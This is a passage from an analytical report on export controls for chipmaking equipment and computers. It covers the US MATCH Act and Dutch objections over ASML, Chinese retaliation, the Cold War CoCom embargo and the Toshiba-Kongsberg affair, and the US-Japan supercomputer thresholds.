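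The final push for the MATCH Act came largely from a hearing about a different product. Lawmakers from both parties had just questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about the diversion of his company's chips to China, and the hearing made them more willing to support export controls in general. The Act concerns lithography equipment, which is made largely by different companies in countries that had no part in the diversion.

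### What the allies and the companies say

The bill's supporters want to close a gap in export controls, and Baumgartner says it would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment from being sold to China". The April text also contains a commercial argument, with a call for "a level global playing field". When controls stop American toolmakers from making a sale, foreign competitors can step in and take the customer. The text also includes an objection to Chinese equipment makers using American or allied components to build machines that would make the controls pointless.

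The Dutch government's opposition to the bill has grown. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington to discuss it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Dutch IT Channel, *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*). In November the government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

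On 26 November the Dutch cabinet said the Netherlands would not have the law dictated to it (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet over Match Act*, 2026). The same day, the Dutch lower house called on the US Congress not to pass the Match Act "in this form" (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026).

Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced on 4 December that the cabinet would send Congress a letter of its own. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) quotes him calling the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given "the existing rules and agreements that we already have". He may well have meant the 2023 deal. Nobody has published its text, so outsiders can't check whether the Netherlands has kept to it.

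Jetten and McGuire mostly disagree about whether the sales that the Dutch government still allows are dangerous, rather than about the facts. The government requires a licence for ASML's immersion DUV machines, as Jetten's remark implies, but it can still grant one, which is McGuire's complaint. The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, has argued that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage.

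Jetten also said that Europe must be able to decide for itself about its economic future, a concern that paying ASML would not address. The game leaves this out because B's payoffs include only what it gains from selling or restricting, not any value it places on making the choice itself. A government that values its independence may resist a penalty even when resisting does it more harm than giving in, if only to discourage further penalties.

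Jetten says other European governments have offered support, and The Hague Insider describes European allies joining a last-minute diplomatic campaign in Washington. Some have their own interests at stake. Germany, for example, makes optics and lasers for ASML's machines, and the April text names both among the components that officials must consider as chokepoints. The EU's 2023 anti-coercion regulation also lets it respond with trade measures when a foreign country uses trade or investment restrictions to force a policy choice on the Union or a member state. Using the regulation against the United States over ASML would need broad support among member states and would risk a much larger trade conflict.

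Japan has as much reason to object as the Netherlands. The April text would cover Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, and Japan's rules fall short of it in much the same places as the Dutch rules. Both governments also worry about retaliation. But Japan, unlike the Netherlands, can change its export law without asking 26 other countries.

ASML's main argument is that the bill would backfire. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects the bill to speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report cited in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because a Chinese factory that can't buy a foreign machine has to try a local one, and its orders help the local maker improve. But China was already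 trying to replace foreign machines, and ASML's sales do nothing to stop it. It is hard to tell how much the bill would add to that effort.

ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026) reports JPMorgan's lower estimate, in which ASML's revenue could be 10% below projections and its earnings per share about 12% below. If the whole revenue loss fell on sales to China, ASML would lose roughly half of its business there. In the bank's worst case, ASML would also lose up to half of its revenue from servicing existing immersion DUV machines.

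### Chinese retaliation

China can also make restricting less attractive. Suppose it retaliates against B for joining A's controls, which reduces B's payoff from restricting by 2, to 2. Neither of A's earlier measures then works. With the payment of 4.5, B would get 6.5 from restricting and 8 from selling. With the penalty, it would get 2 from restricting and 3.5 from selling. A would have to raise the payment or the penalty above 6.

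China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over critical minerals. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its first rules on DUV machines, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. China produces nearly all the world's gallium. Chinese officials said the measure was not aimed at any particular country, much as Japan's trade minister had said of Japan's controls that spring.

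Beijing was more direct on 3 December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after BIS issued its new equipment rules. The ban did not apply to the Netherlands or Japan, which had written their own controls and were exempt from much of the American rule.

In October 2025 China went further and announced a rule much like the American ones. Certain goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Rare earths are a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other products, and China dominates their refining. Officials would decide case by case whether to grant licences for uses in advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its user restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted company. When Presidents Trump and Xi met at the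 end of October, China agreed to suspend its rule for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend its ownership rule for the same period. China had used the threat to win relief from an American export control, which gave it a good reason to use such threats again.

At the same time, the Dutch government was dealing with Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap parts that carmakers buy by the billion. On 30 September 2025 the government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power to block the company's decisions, saying it feared Europe would lose production and know-how. Dutch court papers showed that American officials had earlier discussed with the Dutch government whether Nexperia would have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape American restrictions.

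China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which do the final packaging for most of the company's chips. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to allow exceptions in November, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order.

The dispute over the Dutch government's intervention in a company's management shows how exposed a partner can be. China did not need advanced technology to put pressure on The Hague, and much of the damage fell on car factories in other countries, whose owners had their own reasons to want the dispute settled. The case isn't a direct test of what China would do about ASML, because the Dutch government had not imposed an export control.

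In July, Beijing denounced the measures in the American defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the MATCH Act passes, the United States would penalize a partner for selling to China, but China could penalize it for complying.

### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried a friendlier approach. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing but has since joined.

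Members declare that they will cooperate on investment and supply chains, reduce risky dependencies, and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The last of these touches on export controls, but the declaration is a political statement that a country can sign without changing any of its export rules. It contains no list of controlled items, no licensing policy, and no penalty for a member that keeps selling.

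This helps explain why the Netherlands could join while it was fighting the MATCH Act. Membership offers help with problems that the Nexperia affair and the mineral restrictions had made urgent, such as finding suppliers outside China. It also gives the Dutch government another channel to Washington at a time when it needs one. Membership does not require ASML to give up any sales, and the Dutch government still decides on ASML's licences.

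For the same reason, Pax Silica can do little by itself to bring about joint restrictions. If A gives B a benefit of 3 whatever B does, B gets 11 from selling and 7 from restricting, so it still sells. The benefit would change B's decision only if B had to restrict to receive it. Pax Silica could still help indirectly if new sources of minerals made Chinese retaliation less damaging, but mines and refineries take years to build, and the April version of the MATCH Act would give allies 240 days.

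## What did CoCom achieve against the Soviet bloc?

The chip controls have a Cold War precedent. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what their companies could not sell to the Soviet Union and other communist countries. CoCom was based on an informal understanding and worked mostly in secret, much like the 2023 deal on chipmaking equipment. But it had a permanent office in Paris, common lists and regular meetings, which the countries that supply chip technology today lack.

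### How CoCom worked

The United States began licensing exports to Europe in March 1948 and then asked the countries that received Marshall Plan aid to adopt similar controls. According to the Department of Commerce's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret staff study, American diplomats at first approached each country separately. Britain and France drew up a joint list much shorter than the American one, and by mid-1949 officials had concluded that they needed a common forum. Six governments met in Paris that October and formed the Consultative Group, in which ministers or heads of delegation set general policy. CoCom, its working committee, first met in February 1950. By 1955 the members were Japan and all NATO countries except Iceland. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989.

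CoCom's members never signed a treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement", meaning that members expected one another to comply but had no legal duty to. The United States still had influence over them. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, argues that the first control lists mostly reflected American interests because the allies depended on American money. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which denied aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc.

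CoCom kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use industrial goods. In the 1950s members banned the sale of some industrial goods, limited the quantity of others and monitored the rest. A revision in August 1954 cut the number of banned items from about 260 to 170 and the number with quantity limits from about 90 to 20. Later reviews sometimes changed very little. In one, described in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, members started with 120 items, removed five and added five others.

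Every CoCom decision needed unanimous consent. When the United States wanted to add an item to the control list and several allies objected, its diplomats would try to win them over until only one still objected, then let the other members press the holdout. The Department of Commerce thought this often worked, and that CoCom could not exist without each member's veto.

A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item. Suppose a West German company wanted to sell a machine tool to a factory near Moscow in the 1980s. The government in Bonn could decide alone if the tool was in the less sensitive half of the dual-use list. Otherwise it had to send the request to Paris and argue that the tool no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. The other members had 18 days to respond, with a possible two-week extension, and a single refusal blocked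 the sale.

During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members made thousands of requests for exceptions a year, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). The United States made many of them. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. In January 1982, CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years.

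Each government was responsible for enforcement. CoCom had a staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000, and it could not punish a member that ignored the rules. Its main safeguard against diversion was a pair of documents in which the importing country's government certified that the goods would come under its own export controls and later confirmed that they had arrived. These made it harder to send a machine to Moscow through Vienna, but they did nothing to stop a company from shipping directly to Moscow and falsely describing the goods.

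A case from 1976 shows how the honour system could penalize a company that followed the rules. An American manufacturer, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. American officials refused, then changed their minds because French companies were already selling comparable presses. The officials took the case to CoCom, which rejected the sale because France had never admitted to its own sales. The Soviet Union got its presses from France instead.

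### The stricter list for China

After China entered the Korean War, the United States wanted a separate organization to control trade with the Far East. Britain, France and Canada refused, according to the State Department's *Brief Résumé of the Five Country Meeting on Export Security Controls*. In November 1952 the members instead set up a China Committee, or ChinCom, within the existing structure. Its embargo went further than the one on the Soviet bloc, and officials called the gap the "China differential". Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes CoCom as part of a long-term competition with another superpower and ChinCom as a punishment for China's intervention in Korea.

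The differential was easy to get around. A member that could not sell an item to China could often sell it to Eastern Europe, and the buyer there could send it on. Japan complained that the 1954 cuts to the Soviet list had made this worse. It said that Western European companies had gained customers in Eastern Europe, and that some of the goods went on to China, while Japanese companies had gained almost nothing. The Department of Commerce predicted in 1955 that the other members would demand looser controls on China as soon as tensions in Asia eased.

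They did so within two years. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would treat China like the Soviet Union, and most other members followed. CoCom absorbed ChinCom the same year, according to Marks's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. The United States kept a near-total embargo on China until the Nixon years, but without its allies. The unanimity requirement had made the stricter list hard to agree on, but it could not keep members applying the list once an important supplier had decided to leave.

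### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in late 1979 or early 1980, when a Soviet trade organization asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, to find a supplier of large milling machines. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. The Soviet buyers wanted the machines to run on controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, Wicken's (1988) study of the Norwegian side of the affair, the buyers also insisted on machines of a quality that CoCom did not allow.

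Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for about $17 million. Each could cut ship propellers up to 11 metres across. Kongsberg's part of the sale was worth about $2 million.

CoCom allowed machine-tool controllers that handled two axes at a time, but the ones Kongsberg supplied handled nine. An axis is an independent direction in which a machine can move or turn its tool. A propeller blade is a twisted surface, and a machine that moves along many axes at once can follow the twist closely and leave the blade smooth. A smoother propeller makes less noise, which makes a submarine harder to detect.

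Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both lied about the equipment in their export licence applications. Toshiba Machine declared a simpler two-axis model for an electric utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg declared a two-axis controller. Customs officers in both countries checked the papers rather than the machines. Toshiba Machine delivered the equipment in 1983 and early 1984, and engineers from both companies helped install it at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports a second Toshiba Machine contract, for four five-axis machines worth $10.7 million, which the company disguised as drilling machines.

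Toshiba Machine had previously refused Soviet requests. Lind and Mastanduno say it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment in violation of the rules. French officials later defended those sales, saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

Accounts of how the sale came to light differ. In the Japanese version, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, Hitori Kumagai, demanded money for his silence and wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when Toshiba wouldn't pay. American defence officials said they had pieced the story together from clues. Both accounts may be true. American officials told Norway about the sale in January 1987, and a Detroit newspaper published the story that April. A law firm that Toshiba hired to investigate found evidence of silenced whistle-blowers and burned records, according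 to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*.

#### The damage

One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on submarine detection over the next 15 to 20 years to make up for it. Bown cites $8 billion, and King's College London found claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, traces the $30 billion figure mainly to an exaggerated claim that the United States would need to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines.

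The sale very probably helped the Soviet navy, but nobody has shown by how much. Soviet submarines became much quieter, but the Soviet Union had also made advances of its own, and it had learned from John Walker, an American who spied for it, that propeller noise was giving its submarines away. The machines began work in late 1983 at the earliest, so they can't explain any quieting before then. By June 1987 American officials had changed their minds about which machines mattered, and thought that the shipyard had used the five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers.

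#### The response

Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager with giving false information and began reviewing every export licence Kongsberg had received since 1970. The government also proposed a new export control law and an increase of about 50% in its licensing staff, which had only six officials.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, at an estimated cost to the company of more than $100 million, and police arrested two of its employees. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned. A Japanese court imposed a fine of only $15,000 nearly a year later, but the government raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and promised to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Almost three years after the scandal, the National Academies found that Japan was committed to a far more rigorous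 export control system than before.

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers in front of the Capitol. The Senate voted to ban all imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed the ban because allies might retaliate or lose interest in CoCom, and American companies that relied on Toshiba parts lobbied against it. Congress passed a milder version in the 1988 trade act. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years and barred Toshiba, the parent company of Toshiba Machine, from government contracts for the same period, with exceptions for equipment the American military needed.

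The 1988 act also let the United States punish foreign companies for future violations and sue them for the cost of restoring its military position. But Bown points out that the more an ally's companies stood to lose from such penalties, the more reason the ally had to keep new items off the list, which it could do because decisions had to be unanimous. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would avoid that problem by having American agencies draw up the list, but allies would have no say in it.

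### What secrecy kept from parliaments

Governments published national control lists so that exporters would know the rules, and outsiders could work out much of CoCom's list from those. But outsiders could not see who had proposed an item, which governments had objected or what exceptions each government had obtained. According to Wrubel, the secrecy was meant to keep sensitive information from the Soviet Union and to protect member governments from political opposition at home. Such opposition was a concern in countries such as France and Italy, where communist parties held many seats in parliament.

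CoCom had no treaty, so governments had no text to put before their parliaments for approval. Legislators could still change national export laws, as Congress did in 1988, but they had little control over the joint decisions those laws implemented. A Norwegian member of parliament could vote for tougher penalties on illegal exports of milling machines, but had no public record of whether Norway had supported the two-axis limit. A minister could blame CoCom for an unpopular control, even though any member could have vetoed it.

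Some dealings were secret even from other members. In July 1954 Britain and the United States agreed that Britain would hold back certain financial controls and use them to bargain with other governments for tighter rules on goods in transit. The State Department wrote in a telegram that this should "of course, remain secret" between the two.

Secrecy also made violations easier to ignore, because legislators could hardly object to what they did not know about. Wrubel writes that until the Toshiba case, the United States overlooked evasion by its allies because it feared that a confrontation could destroy CoCom.

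CoCom's secrecy did not help its public support. Wicken found that the rules had little legitimacy in Norway, where many people, especially in business, saw them as a way for the United States to gain a trade advantage. A Norwegian technical magazine complained that American companies could sell computers to the Soviet Union almost freely while Norwegian companies had to slow theirs down first. The Norwegian government would have had trouble answering this complaint in public because the discussions behind the rules were confidential.

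### How much did the embargo slow the Soviet Union?

The Department of Commerce concluded in 1955 that CoCom had hindered the Soviet military build-up but had not prevented it. It argued that without CoCom, Western countries would have competed for Soviet customers and undone the American controls. The department was judging a policy it helped run and offered no measurements. Its reasoning is limited but sound, because it describes the same backfilling that worried American officials in 2022.

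Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, similarly concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay Soviet progress.

| Estimate | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, 1978 | Controls contributed to a lead of two to five years | Lind and Mastanduno |
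| CIA, 1982 | Weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits | Lind and Mastanduno |
| Defense Department, 1980s | The lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s | Lind and Mastanduno |
| CIA, 1986 | The Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind, and controls were "possibly" a factor | Merton |

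The CIA's estimate of the gap in the mid-1980s was about twice the Defense Department's. The agencies may have measured different things, since a country can copy a chip in a laboratory years before its factories can produce it reliably. They also viewed export controls differently. The Defense Department wanted stricter enforcement, and its figures made theft look very damaging, while the CIA's economists had long doubted that controls did much. None of the estimates shows how large the gap would have been without an embargo.

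The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology despite CoCom's embargo. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. By then roughly a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The embargo leaked, but the scale of this effort suggests that it restricted something the Soviet Union badly wanted, because a government would not need a thousand agents to get what it could easily buy. Merton calls the intense Soviet lobbying against the controls perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they worked.

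#### The Soviet economy

Many historians attribute the Soviet Union's technological lag more to its own economy than to CoCom. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing a new machine could make them miss one. Several ministries and intelligence services might bid against one another and the state tourism agency for the same IBM computer. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found many of them unused and 85% of design offices still copying drawings by hand. Copying Western chips also kept the Soviet Union behind, because the West had moved on to newer ones by the time a Soviet factory could produce the copy.

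Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, found that even studies designed to detect an effect of the controls had not produced substantial evidence of a large one. They also point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, and that the technology gap with the West never closed. If the embargo had been the main obstacle, Soviet industry should have gained a lot of ground in the 1970s. This is a weak test, though, because Western technology was advancing quickly at the same time and many controls stayed in place.

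#### Why the causes are hard to separate

Some of what looked like Soviet incompetence was a result of the embargo, because a factory with a smuggled machine could not call the manufacturer for training, repairs or spare parts. But waste in the Soviet economy also limited the embargo's effect, since controlling the export of a machine that would have stood unused in a warehouse achieved nothing.

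An embargo does more damage to a country whose industry can make good use of foreign machines, at least until that country learns to make them itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would buy 100 foreign machines in an open market and an embargo reduces that to 60. If its industry can make good use of only 20% of the machines it gets, the number of useful ones falls from 20 to 12, a loss of eight. If its industry can use 80%, the number falls from 80 to 48, a loss of 32, or four times as many.

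An observer looking back at the Soviet Union can see only the 12 useful machines. Measuring the embargo's contribution would also require knowing how many machines the country would have bought without it and how well it would have used them, neither of which can be observed. The evidence supports Hanson's "probably", but not an estimate of how many years CoCom gained.

### Is China a harder target?

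Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, goods leak and allies quarrel. They expect all three problems to be worse with China.

They argue that lists grow because almost any advanced civilian technology can help an army. The Bucy Report of 1976, written by a Pentagon task force, shows how lists can grow even when officials try to be selective. The report argued that the United States should worry less about finished products than about the knowledge needed to design and make them. It recommended concentrating on detailed manufacturing instructions, "keystone" production and testing equipment, and products that came with extensive technical guidance. It aimed to preserve the American lead for as long as possible, since the Soviet Union would probably catch up eventually. American controls on chipmaking equipment follow much the same logic.

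Know-how serves civilian and military factories alike. The Pentagon turned the report's advice into a list of critical technologies about 800 pages long. The report also favoured controls on ordinary computers, because widespread use would give Soviet society what it called "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Political crises added to the pressure for wider controls. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a plant that used Western equipment, and exports that had seemed harmless became a scandal in Washington.

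CoCom's history only partly supports this lesson. Its members cut the list of banned goods by a third in 1954, dropped the extra controls on China in 1957 and granted thousands of exceptions in the 1970s. The lists grew when the United States felt threatened and shrank when its allies wanted trade. The chip controls have expanded several times since 2022, but the 2026 decision to consider H200 sales to China shows that they can also be loosened.

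The Toshiba case illustrates the second lesson, and a dispute over a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union illustrates the third. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, President Reagan imposed sanctions and extended them to European companies helping to build the pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, one of his closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts.

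Cooperation against China has a weaker basis than CoCom had. Most of CoCom's members belonged to a military alliance against the Soviet Union, and the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of their trade. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China, and China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate in ways that the Soviet Union could not. Above all, Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at using and improving foreign technology. Lind and Mastanduno therefore expect controls to weaken over time, and they oppose a new CoCom because a formal organization would force allies to choose sides openly.

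Marks, by contrast, believes that export controls were critical to the West's victory in the Cold War, and he wants the United States to organize a new CoCom with effective enforcement. His main evidence is how backward Russia looked after the Berlin Wall fell, but the failures of central planning could explain that just as well. He also concedes that Soviet isolation made the controls easier to enforce. Galeev and Sastry say that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", though they call enforcement its weak point and expect less from today's controls.

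China's ability to absorb technology makes every leaked machine more valuable to China, as Lind and Mastanduno stress. But as the calculation above shows, this ability also makes every machine China fails to get a bigger loss, until Chinese companies can build a substitute.

The best reason to expect more from the chip controls than from CoCom is that fewer companies can break them. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the United States and its close allies control the supply of advanced chip technology, but say the same was true of CoCom's goods. The two cases look different at the level of individual companies, however. Kongsberg had worked with machine tool makers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain on potentially dangerous sales to the Soviet Union, so a control on milling machines had to hold in all those countries as well as in Norway and Japan. The Dutch government can stop exports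 of EUV machines by itself, and a control on immersion DUV machines requires only the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate.

Supplier concentration helps less in controlling finished chips, because thousands of companies around the world buy them and any buyer can resell them. Chips are also easier to smuggle, since several fit in a shoebox, while a lithography machine is enormous and depends on its maker for service.

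## How did earlier joint controls on powerful computers fare?

Supercomputers in the 1980s could cost tens of millions of dollars each, and a handful of American and Japanese companies made them in small numbers. The United States and Japan agreed to jointly control sales of the machines and later set a numerical limit on computing power, which makes this arrangement the closest technical precedent for the chip controls.

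### Two suppliers and an unpublished list

When Japanese supercomputers began to compete with American ones in the early 1980s, the United States opened talks with Japan, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their exports. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study sponsored by the US Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how the arrangement worked. For seven years it covered a list of the ten or so fastest computers, identified by name. The United States published no rules, and officials told manufacturers informally which machines were covered and what safeguards a sale required. The companies came to see these decisions as arbitrary and suspected that Japanese producers faced looser standards.

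In June 1991 the governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Each gained 30 days to review the other's licence applications. White House press secretary Fitzwater (1991) announced that the governments would consult before every export to a country that raised security or proliferation concerns, and that they hoped to bring in European countries with new suppliers. No European country seems to have joined by February 1994, when the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) rule *Computers* (1994) still referred to a single "partner in the supercomputer regime".

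No public document shows a similar mutual review of licences in the 2023 deal on chipmaking equipment.

### Guards beside the computer

India's purchase of a Cray supercomputer shows the conditions buyers had to accept. India wanted the machine to forecast the monsoon, but the same machine could have helped to design nuclear weapons. Negotiators took a year to reach a tentative agreement on safeguards for a $15 million computer (The Christian Science Monitor, *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*). In October 1987 India settled for a less powerful model than it had requested (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). The computer stayed under direct American security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, 1996, *Fray over Cray*).

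The guards helped keep other Indian users off the weather service's Cray. India's space agency needed 12 to 18 hours to process one airborne radar image on its own mainframe. According to an account in Geospatial World, it ruled out using the Cray because an American-appointed gatekeeper watched who came in and what they ran, and it considered Indian-built computers instead. Indian aeronautical engineers also failed to get access, and Cray officials cited their complaints as proof that the safeguards worked, according to a news report reproduced in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray had a reason to say this because it wanted to sell India another machine, but the space agency's experience supports the claim.

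The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) contains a list of 30 conditions that officials could attach to a licence. Among other things, they could require that:

- security staff guard the computer, inspect its usage logs daily and send monthly reports, with guidance from the exporter's representatives
- an independent consultant audit its use every quarter, at the buyer's expense
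- the buyer get American permission before connecting it to an outside network or, in general, installing remote terminals
- the exporter do all the maintenance and keep the few spare parts on site under its own control.

Officials could also require the computer to have two modes. Users could write and test a program in development mode, but they could use the machine's full power only in production mode. Before a program could run in production mode, the guards and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it matched the approved purpose. Nobody could then change it without further approval.

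Such supervision was practical for a few expensive machines in known buildings, but it did not cover machines below the threshold. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a sale that American reviewers had opposed because outsiders could not enter the site. After the United States raised its threshold in 1996, the computer no longer needed a security plan, and officials could approve the sale.

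### A threshold that doubled every 13 months

The MTOPS figure was a computer's "composite theoretical performance". Exporters calculated it by working out how fast each processor could do arithmetic, adjusting for the length of the numbers (a 32-bit operation counted for two-thirds of a 64-bit one), and combining the results for all the processors. Like total processing performance, today's measure for AI chips, it came from technical specifications rather than a test on real work.

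In 1996 the United States also sorted the world into four tiers, an approach it revived in the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of 2025:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence.
- Tier 2, which included South Korea and much of Latin America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.
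- Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

The tiers changed along with the thresholds. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to Tier 1. By the time of the Bureau's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002), Tier 2 no longer existed and most of its former members were in Tier 1.

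The table combines figures from these rules with later ones from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The 1991 and 1994 figures define a supercomputer, while the others are licence thresholds for Tier 3.

| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
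| August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 974-fold in ten years and seven months, doubling about every 13 months on average. The pace was very uneven, with the civilian threshold rising by only 76% between January 1996 and August 1999, then more than fifteenfold in the next 29 months. A single Nvidia H200 can now perform about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, roughly 180 times as many as the 2002 threshold allowed for a whole computer.

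### Ordinary processors caught up

Office computers soon became as fast as the machines the controls were meant for. When Bill Clinton first visited Silicon Valley after his election, a Silicon Graphics employee asked him to raise the threshold because her company's workstations now exceeded it. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor performed at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected to sell one that autumn with 6,100 MTOPS, 31 times the level that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

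Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to decide whether any threshold could still work. They started from three premises: important military problems require powerful computers, countries of concern have the skills to use them, and suppliers can control the machines. They then looked for a range of performance high enough that suppliers could control the machines, but low enough to cover important military uses.

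In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues estimated that governments could control only computers rated above 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of military uses started at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. The United States adopted a threshold of 7,000 for civilian buyers in Tier 3, which was high enough to enforce and low enough to cover both groups. But Goodman and colleagues expected the minimum controllable level to rise to 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and above 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, within about five years no enforceable threshold would be low enough to cover the starting level of either group.

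These estimates were rough because the team had only about three months for the study. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. The researchers could not establish which countries were able to use the computers for which military purposes, because the American government had not collected the information systematically.

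More frequent updates would have made the thresholds less arbitrary. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them to advances in computing. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year. But indexing only keeps a threshold above the speed of ordinary computers, and does not prevent military work that those computers have become fast enough to do.

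### Many small machines

Buyers could also get around the threshold by linking small computers into a cluster. Eight computers of 4,000 MTOPS each would have had a nominal total of 32,000, more than the August 2000 threshold of 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. An Indian facility on the American list of restricted buyers advertised its own cluster design. GAO concluded that controls focused on individual machines were ineffective.

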